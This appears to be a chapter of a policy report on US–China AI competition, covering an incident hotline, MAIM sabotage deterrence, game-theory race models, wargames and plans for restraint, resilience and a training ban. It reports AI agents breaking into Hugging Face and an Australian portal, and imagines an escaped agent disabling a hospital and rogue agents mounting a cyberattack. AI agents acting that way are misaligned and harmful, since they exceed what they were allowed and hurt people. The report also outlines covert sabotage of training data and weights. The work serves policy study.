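That week Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when they would be negotiated.

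These statements are consistent if Trump objects to a world body making rules but not to a deal between the two leading powers. He has told reporters that nobody else is a leading player. A bilateral deal would be quicker to negotiate, but it would leave out every other country where an agent might be built or cause harm.

### What an incident channel needs

The 1963 hotline carried messages between leaders who mostly knew what their own forces were doing. An AI channel is harder to use because a government may not know what a company's AI agents have done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

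OpenAI needed a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to work out that its agents had probably done it. If the victim had been Chinese, American officials could have sincerely denied any involvement throughout that week. Existing reporting deadlines are not much help. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. China has much shorter deadlines for reporting some cyberattacks, but they mainly bind the organisation whose network is hit, which may not know where the agent came from.

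The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sending a notice. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. The break-in at the Australian portal would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Officials could miss important notices among hundreds of trivial ones if the threshold were low, but they would have to judge the harm before they understood it if the threshold were high. As a compromise, the governments could send a short notice early, on a low threshold, and involve senior officials only if the harm grew. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thought that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

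Someone also has to receive the notice and understand it. In May, trade negotiators on both sides were handling most AI matters, according to Fudan University. They talk often, which helps, but they can't judge whether a log is genuine. Under Biden, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks, while China treated the talks more as a way to steady overall relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Beijing no longer knows whom in Washington it can talk to.

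Even a well-staffed channel fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology urge the two governments to talk regularly before they need to. Monthly test messages would be an easy way to start.

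Finally, the channel must protect secrets. A notice that explains how an agent broke in also exposes a flaw that the recipient could exploit elsewhere, and a detailed account of the agent's behaviour reveals how capable it is. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could trust it with sensitive information. Each side could limit its notices to the time of the incident, the systems affected and how to stop the agent, and leave out how the model works. That would be enough to protect a hospital, but investigators would want more.

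### An agent disables a hospital

Chan gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose this happens in Chengdu, China. The hospital's computers stop working and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Investigators trace the commands to rented servers in the United States, and the commands' speed and pattern suggest an AI agent. They can't tell whether it escaped from a company's test or whether an intelligence agency sent it.

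Without a channel, Chinese officials call the American embassy and any American officials they know. The Americans deny everything, as they would whether or not they had attacked. If Beijing suspects an attack, it may want to disable something in return before more of its hospitals fail.

In the scenario with a working channel, the American company notices the escape and reports it to its government within an hour. Technical staff then send China the time, the affected addresses and a command that stops the agent. Chinese engineers try the command and it works. An American agency that wanted the hospital offline would be unlikely to send a working stop command.

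Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Chinese officials begin with a 40 percent belief that the attack is deliberate:

| What they receive that night | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after a deliberate attack | Belief afterwards that it is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial, with no channel in place | 100% | 95% | 39% |
| A notice with a working stop command | 50% | 5% | 6% |
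| No such notice, although a channel exists | 50% | 95% | 56% |

The last row shows that silence becomes suspicious once a channel exists, a danger that gets little attention. If American companies take a week to recognise their own agents, as OpenAI did, Chinese officials hear nothing on the first night and become more suspicious than they would have been without a channel. If companies caught 90 percent of such accidents within hours, instead of the 50 percent assumed here, silence after an accident would be rare, but when it happened, Chinese officials would put the probability of a deliberate attack at 86 percent. Governments should therefore impose domestic reporting duties before they rely on the channel, or at least at the same time.

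The agent might also belong to someone outside any American company or agency, such as a criminal in a third country who rented the servers and ran a model whose weights anyone can download. Washington could then offer to share the server company's records and help cut the agent off, which would be more convincing than a denial. But a late notice would prove very little, because a hostile government could let its attack run for three days and then claim to have discovered an accident.

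### Whether accidents lower tension

A shared accident can give rivals a reason to talk without looking weak. After the OpenAI incidents, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a hotline could be "a step in the right direction." He noted that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, neither the US nor China had a clear way to assure the other that it was not under attack.

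There is some evidence that the accidents helped. Bessent proposed the channel two months after the Hugging Face attack, and it is designed for that kind of event. Trump, who was reluctant to add guardrails in September, announced joint ones in November. But by then he had other reasons to do so. American voters had just shown that they opposed unlimited building of data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director. The dialogue itself can't have been a response to the attack, since the presidents agreed to it in May. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April may have had more to do with their agreement.

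Meanwhile, the competition continued almost unchanged. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA reported that a Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". The new chip rules came the next day.

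In one interview, Bessent both praised the understanding on military AI and said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump announced the guardrails at the same press conference where he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

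The accidents seem to have given the two governments something to talk about without making either less eager to win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, plausibly suggested that both have little desire to slow down because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

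The claim has also not been tested in a hard case. The best-known victims were Hugging Face, an Australian portal and the US government's own websites, so Washington never had to persuade Beijing that an attack on China was an accident. An agent that shut down a Chinese hospital could easily raise tension before anyone could explain.

Trump told Fox News that Xi would come to the Miami summit in December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The presidents still have much trade business left from Shenzhen, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the truce that ends in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected more retaliation once the new Congress met, and told CNA that the chance to preserve the calm was therefore shrinking. If the presidents have time for AI, naming the people who will staff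 the channel would do more good than another general promise.

Both governments promised to report incidents, but the sudden release of a human-level agent that did exactly what its makers wanted would not count as one. Beijing would want to know what Washington planned to do with the agent, and any reassurance would face the commitment problem, because Beijing could not be sure Washington would keep its word. The two governments could at least extend the channel to planned releases. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Similar notice before an AI release would reduce the surprise, though a government that feared the model might use the extra day to try to stop it.

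## Threatening to sabotage a rival's project: the deterrence proposal of 2025

A government that learned of a rival's coming AI release could try to stop it by sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the fear of such sabotage could deter great powers from bidding for AI dominance, because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear missiles because the other could fire back.

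Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argued against an American crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended such a programme, similar to the Manhattan Project. The three thought China would act before such a project could succeed.

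### How the threat is meant to work

If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, it would have a reason to disable the project whether or not the Americans could keep control of the AI. If they kept control, they might be able to dominate China, and if they lost it, everyone would be in danger, including China. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project.

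Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures, starting with the quietest:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building, where, and who works on it.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly damage the training data or the model's weights, so that the finished model is disappointing.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre itself.
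5. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or the two sides slide into a wider conflict.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Its precedent for the second step, covert sabotage, is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

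A state could try to escape the threat by putting its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during those extra years, and building underground would not protect it from a disloyal engineer.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists, because AI projects are easy to damage, but that it needs maintenance. In their view, rival powers should tell each other how they would escalate, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. The powers should also build large data centres far from cities, improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles, and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. Each side could use the threat of sabotage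 to demand inspections, which would help it tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots.

The last idea, inspections, is the most promising, since a state might accept inspectors if the alternative is sabotage. But inspections would require the kind of agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach over the Baruch Plan, and a government that can get such an agreement may have less need to threaten sabotage.

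### Seeing what the rival is doing

MAIM can deter a bid for dominance only if the other side would notice the bid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Satellites can photograph a giant data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The size of a computing cluster is also an imperfect guide to what it can produce. R1 surprised Washington even though DeepSeek reported using only a small cluster for the model behind it.

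Spies could fill some of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues say that at most AI companies, a single unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would let a foreign agency follow the work. That may well be true, but reading a company's messages does not necessarily reveal what its models can do. Even with all the logs, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

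Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a secret bid, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of the years with a bid and 10 percent of the years without one. Fewer than one alarm in six would then be real. A government that attacked at every alarm would mostly attack projects that did not threaten it, but waiting for certainty might leave it too late to stop a real bid.

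### Where the threshold lies

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about projects in which AI systems improve AI with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock, and think that even a tenfold speed-up would squeeze a decade of progress into a year.

This line is hard to draw in practice. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers. A company could hand a little more of its research to such agents every month, and no single month's change would seem to justify an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, also expects gradual change. He thinks superintelligence would come through many small steps, and unevenly, so a country might lead in programming but make little progress in biology.

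A vague threshold can still deter a state that has a choice, because a state that doesn't know where the line is may stay well away from it. But companies in both countries want to automate their research for ordinary commercial reasons, and they won't know when to stop if the line is vague. Both sides also have to draw the line in the same place, or one of them will attack a project that the other thought was permitted.

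### Whether sabotage would work, and stay limited

The Stuxnet worm probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, but the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that it slowed Iran's enrichment only temporarily. This makes it a less encouraging precedent for sabotage than it looks. An AI developer might recover faster, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. A team that discovers damage can go back to the last good copy, unless the attacker has reached that too.

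Physical attacks would do more lasting harm, but Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies less to attacks on a training run than to attacks on a finished model. The largest training runs need many chips working closely together, so an attacker might only have to disable a few big sites. A finished model can run in any suitable data centre, so the attacker would have to find nearly all of them.

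After a sudden release, it is therefore too late for MAIM, which relies on a threat meant to stop a project before it succeeds. Once a human-level agent is running in dozens of places, a strike on the building where its developer trained it would punish the developer without removing the agent. Mazarr adds that a state that expects an attack has a reason to hurry, since a superintelligence might protect it. The threat could therefore speed up the project.

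Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage for covert sabotage because it hides the attacker's work. But a country that doesn't know it has been sabotaged doesn't learn that continuing is dangerous. Engineers who know that rivals practise sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary bug, and their government may then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

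How far the damage spreads depends partly on how careful the attacker is. Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers but physically damaged only the specific equipment it was designed to target. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers spread through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017, had no such limit. It shut down the shipping company Maersk and disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania, and the US government put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

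Data centres are also shared. A hospital may keep its records on machines next to the ones that train a model, and both need the same cooling. Building data centres in remote places would keep missiles away from cities, but it would not protect a distant hospital that relies on an AI agent running there. If patients died because of an attack on a training run, their country would be unlikely to treat the attack as a limited measure.

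### A race as a game

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* to study when two countries would hold back without being forced to. In their model, two identical countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and a faster pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner gets A, and the loser, which can still use the technology, gets a smaller amount B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger of catastrophe.

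The result depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from speeding up alone, is larger than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the payoffs for two different values of c are:

| What the countries do | Danger costs each 10 | Danger costs each 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One speeds up | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 51 for it, 19 for the other |
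| Both speed up | 50 each | 35 each |

If the loss from the danger is 10, each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. Both therefore speed up and end up with 50, when they could have had 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. A promise to hold back would not last, because each side would gain by breaking it.

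If the harm from the danger is set at 25, there are two stable outcomes, in which both countries hold back or both speed up, because each does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 64 percent likely (16 ÷ 25) to do the same. Verification helps by raising that estimate, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation will need it even when both countries agree about the danger.

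People who agree about the facts may still disagree about which game describes the AI race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* separates building nuclear weapons from using them. If building them costs 1 and the first side to build them can take 2 from the other, each side gains by building, but both lose 1 if both build. Launching them is a different game because whoever fires first is also destroyed. People who think superintelligence would kill its makers see the AI race as more like a launch.

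The values are also hard to agree on. If a government values winning at 400, the gain from speeding up rises to 76, and even the more dangerous race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives a reason to doubt such high values. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

### When the game is repeated

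Countries can change their pace from year to year, which gives each of them a way to punish the other. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the game continue until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it doesn't. In that case, each country gets C from ordinary progress if both keep to the baseline, while a country that speeds up alone gets F. If the countries have to choose one pace and keep to it, cooperation is stable when:

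((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket is 16 − 10 = 6. If C exceeds F by 1, cooperation holds as long as p is above about 86 percent, so the two countries can hold back only while the chance of AGI in the next round is below about 14 percent. If each can instead threaten to speed up permanently once the other does, and AGI is a long way off, it is enough that both get more in the meantime from holding back together than from racing together. The agreement would be hardest to keep just before AGI arrived, when it mattered most.

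The textbook version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a simpler condition. Let R be each side's payoff in a round when both cooperate, T the payoff from defecting alone, and P the payoff when both defect. δ is the weight each side puts on the next round compared with this one. If one defection ends cooperation for good, a side that always cooperates gets R ÷ (1 − δ) in total, while one that defects now gets T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when:

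δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With R = 3 and P = 1, cooperation requires δ to be at least 0.5 if T = 5, and at least about 0.89 if T = 20. A government that thinks a decisive win is possible believes T is very large, so it will cooperate only if it cares about the next round almost as much as this one.

A decisive win also reduces δ, because the loser may have no next round in which to retaliate. Even a perfectly patient government can't give the next round more weight than its chance of happening. With T at 20, cooperation fails if the chance that the contest ends in any given round is much more than one in ten.

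MAIM can be read as an attempt to reduce T. Suppose that a state whose bid its rival sabotages gets 1, the same as if both had defected:

| Situation | T | R | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 20 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Sabotage stops 80 percent of bids | 4.8 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Sabotage stops 30 percent of bids | 14.3 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Sabotage stops 80 percent of bids, but false alarms hurt states that are cooperating | 4.8 | 2 | 0.74 |

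The threat of sabotage makes cooperation much easier if sabotage is reliable, but hardly matters if it usually fails. If states often sabotage rivals that are keeping the agreement, much of the benefit disappears, because there is less to gain from complying. The table leaves out retaliation, which would make the numbers worse.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game where each can sabotage the other. When they play once, mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. The two sides can find reasons to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous AI only when the model includes dangers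 that build up over time and threaten both, such as misuse or a loss of control.

Root's result supports the expectation of Hendrycks and colleagues that states will turn to sabotage. But under MAIM the threat is supposed to go unused, while in Root's basic game both countries carry it out and end up poorer than if they had cooperated. Repeating Root's game also made the outcome worse, although repetition can make cooperation possible in the textbook game. The outcome evidently depends as much on what states can do to each other between rounds as on how patient they are.

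None of these models predicts what the United States and China will do. Abraham and colleagues list many of their simplifying assumptions, including that both countries know the same facts and value them in the same way, that companies do what their government decides, and that AGI arrives as a single event. In reality, two governments that disagree about the danger could each be playing a different game.

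### What players do in exercises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an AI race simulation, held over four years. Teams acted as governments and leading AI companies and chose what to research, whom to work with and how to deal with rivals. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to make them robust. The security of the AI projects mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

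That is roughly what the theory would predict, which is a reason for caution as well as confidence. The games' designers decided what the technology could do and how much winning was worth, so the players were partly responding to the designers' beliefs about AI races. The findings also come from the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the games predate the agents of 2025 and 2026.

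Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on an exercise from RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Participants play the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They face a sudden crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading, and have to recommend what the president should do.

In another scenario from the series, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on that scenario, the players most needed to know who was responsible before deciding how to deal with other countries. This complicates MAIM, because its more covert steps work best when the victim can't tell who is responsible. A government sabotaged under MAIM while rogue agents were also active might easily blame the wrong party.

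RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, which is too few to estimate how often real officials would make a given choice. Everyone played on the American side, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond. Players also face no real consequences for a wrong guess, so they may be bolder than a real president would be, or more careful because colleagues are watching. Such games are better for finding gaps in preparation than for predicting what people would do.

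### Whether states would really attack

The record of attacks on nuclear programmes mostly supports Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that nuclear powers would bomb each other's data centres. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964, but the United States did not attack. Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, when China had only a few bombs, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out.

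However, fear can outweigh the expected cost. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined actual and planned attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were willing to accept substantial costs if they thought a particular rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. The countries targeted did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the finding may not extend to an attack on the United States or China. But it suggests that a cost-benefit calculation made in calm times poorly predicts what a frightened government will do.

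Neither government seems that frightened yet. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that this could change if one side suddenly saw a prospect of strategic defeat. The sudden release of a highly capable system could create that prospect.

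Several writers argue that racing makes an attack more likely. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in any country's interest. They think it would make nuclear relations less stable and leave too little time for safety research. They also think the benefits may be smaller than supporters of racing assume, since winning might not allow a country to dominate the losers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the premise behind racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also gives rivals a strong reason to attack before it is finished, so racing is more dangerous the more convincing that premise is.

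Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, add several ways in which a race could lead to war without anyone deciding to attack an AI project:

- It would speed up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis.
- A weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.
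- Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.
- A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its forces.

The last danger is a direct consequence of the quiet hacking that MAIM encourages.

Kreps, however, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, that faster development could make great-power relations more stable. Rendall and colleagues accept one version of this argument, that advanced AI might reduce misperception and help monitor arms agreements. But those benefits come only after the systems exist and both sides trust them. The fear of losing the race comes earlier, so racing seems more likely to raise the risk of war than to lower it, at least until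 the race is over.

War still seems much less likely than sabotage. A government that would never fire a missile at a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia might well try to corrupt a training run there, since it could hope to avoid detection. The danger is that a series of such attacks, each too small to provoke a war, leads to one large enough to do so.

### A Cold War with less reassurance

Mazarr points out that MAIM takes its name from the Cold War doctrine of MAD but reverses its logic. MAD kept the peace because each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so neither had to act quickly. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence, to stop something that hasn't happened yet. In war, this would be called a threat of preventive attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

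The comparison with the Cold War is favourable in some respects. Both countries would still have their nuclear submarines, and sabotage can be far less destructive than a nuclear strike, which leaves room for mistakes that would have been catastrophic in 1962. If the threat led to inspections of the largest data centres, it would also secure a kind of access that Cold War negotiators needed decades to get.

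But MAIM would reproduce the security dilemma almost exactly. A company might spread its computing over many sites, check its staff for spies and harden its cooling systems as sensible precautions against criminals, but a rival that relies on being able to sabotage the company would see them as preparations for a bid for dominance. Governments would therefore have a reason to object to protection that hospitals and banks also need. Mazarr would prefer that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing the United States to withstand whatever happens.

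The build-up would also be hard to reverse. To carry out the threat at short notice, each side would need to gain hidden access to the other's data centres and power plants years in advance. A government that wanted to give up this access would have to reveal where it was, and the rival would wonder whether the government had disclosed everything. By contrast, when the United States withdrew its nuclear artillery shells in 1991, everyone knew what they were and roughly where they had been.

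## Three plans to avoid the spiral: restraint, resilience and an agreed slowdown

MAIM tries to keep the peace by making it dangerous to get too far ahead. Two other proposals aim to make a lead less frightening. A leading state could try to convince its rivals that it would never use its lead to destroy them, or each state could prepare to survive a rival's lead. Under a third proposal, the leading states could agree to slow AI development together so that no lead opens up.

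Suppose that on Monday an American company releases a human-level agent that customers use over the internet, and on Tuesday the Chinese government learns what the agent can do. Beijing then has to decide whether it can safely wait, and each plan would affect that decision differently.

### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. They call using the advantage to threaten a rival's survival "trampling." Under their strategy, the United States could still develop the AI, giving up only the freedom to trample. They think this would serve American interests, since a war with a comparable power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

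The rival doesn't have to be certain that it is safe. In Patell and Guest's model, it loses c if it attacks first, and a larger amount, V, if it waits and the other side tramples it. It does better to wait as long as it puts the chance of trampling below c ÷ V. If an attack costs 20 and trampling costs 100, that limit is 20 percent. Some invented beliefs show what restraint could achieve:

| Beijing's situation | A decisive advantage is possible | The US will get it | The US would use it to trample | Chance of trampling | Better choice |
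|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any American restraint | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% | Attack |
| After some restraint | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% | Wait |
| After the same restraint, but sure of the American advantage | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | Attack |

Modest reassurance is enough in the second row, even though Beijing still thinks Washington would probably use its advantage. The same reassurance fails in the last row because Beijing no longer doubts that the advantage is real. News of a human-level agent would bring Beijing's beliefs closer to those in the last row.

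### What would make the promise believable

A decisive advantage might be worth so much that no ordinary penalty would stop a government from using it. Intentions also change, either because different people take office or because power changes the people already there. Patell and Guest therefore ask whether each signal would still matter once the United States had the advantage:

| What the United States does | Example | Patell and Guest's view |
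|---|---|---|
| Pays a cost now that it can't recover | Funding research to make AI follow written rules | Weak, because an aggressive government would pay it too |
| Accepts a penalty for breaking its word | A public promise that puts its reputation at stake | Helpful, but the penalty is probably too small |
| Hands over a deposit that it loses if it attacks | Advanced chips held in another country | More promising, but untried and hard to make large enough |
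| Removes its own ability to attack | AI that can't help to design certain weapons | Completely reassuring if rivals could check it, but that is still very hard |

The top row seems to contradict Kydd's finding that costly concessions can persuade, but the concessions differ in what they take away. Gorbachev's army cuts made the Soviet Union less able to invade Western Europe. Spending money today doesn't reduce what a government could do with AI next year, and an aggressive government has the most to gain from postponing a war until its AI is ready.

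A penalty works only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by taking advantage of its rival and lose 10 in reputation. It would break its promise. If it would also lose chips worth 95, its total loss would be 105, so it would keep the promise. The rival still couldn't tell whether the government was peaceful, but for now it wouldn't need to know.

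Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing many American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The chips would stay there indefinitely, so the United States couldn't wait for their return before attacking. But losing chips that are worth a huge amount today might matter little to a country that AI has made far richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so while attacking the rival.

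Most steps Washington could take soon are weaker. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and Congress could demand more say before an attack. Presidents now sometimes use limited force without asking Congress, report it within 48 hours and stop within 60 days, but an attack by AI might be over before the 48-hour report is due.

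New laws would need careful wording too. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might exclude an attack that machines completed in a few hours. Rules about AI weapons can also backfire, because rivals may take them as a sign that such weapons are nearly ready.

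More speculatively, the United States could build weapons that can't attack first. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which only requires it to track its own location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect whether one has happened, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no stock of ordinary weapons to use instead.

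No president can fully bind the next one. A successor could change the models' instructions, dismiss the cautious officials and ask Congress to repeal the law. Patell and Guest reply that regular diplomacy would give rivals fresh evidence about American intentions, and that the promise only has to last until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. That is a good answer if the rival expects to catch up within a few years. If it expects to fall further behind, it will want something a new president can't undo alone, such as the chips held abroad. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like that today.

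Government restraint matters even though a company owns the agent, because the government can buy the company's services. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Beijing would probably see Monday's agent the same way.

### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

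A government can make itself harder to hurt without anyone's cooperation, whereas restraint works only if the rival believes in it. Frelinger and Mueller propose this kind of resilience in their AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI companies, and the data centres and supplies they depend on, harder to disrupt. It would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which could change quickly. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its later options open, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

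Proposals for resilience draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines are the clearest example. The equivalent for AI might include spare electrical equipment for data centres, copies of important models at several sites, and hospitals that can work for a week without an AI agent.

This approach also eases the commitment problem. If preparation keeps a state's future position close to its present one, the state has much less reason to attack, even if it doesn't trust its rival at all.

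Preparing to survive an attack can look like preparing to start one. Patell and Guest cite bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but reduce a country's losses if it later goes to war. Missile defence can be even more alarming. Suppose China has 600 warheads and an American surprise attack would leave it with 60. If American defences stop half of those, 30 get through, which should deter almost anyone. If AI improves the defences until they stop 95 percent, only three get through. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly because defences could weaken deterrence in this way.

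A government can reduce the alarm by choosing measures that protect its people without weakening the rival's ability to retaliate. Backup power for hospitals threatens nobody, and fixing widely used software protects Chinese users as well as American ones. The military part of the strategy is harder to make unthreatening, because a system that stops enemy drones could also protect an invasion force.

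Defence may also fail or come too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) points out that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, AI may be able to attack important systems before anyone has secured them. Project Glasswing's partners faced a mild version of this problem when they found flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

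Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for the United States, but in the Monday scenario the frightened government is China's. Tougher American data centres would not reassure it. China would need to be able to withstand an American lead, and the United States would have to tolerate Chinese defences against American AI.

### A ban on training more capable models

Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They want governments to stop before anyone builds it. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

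| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

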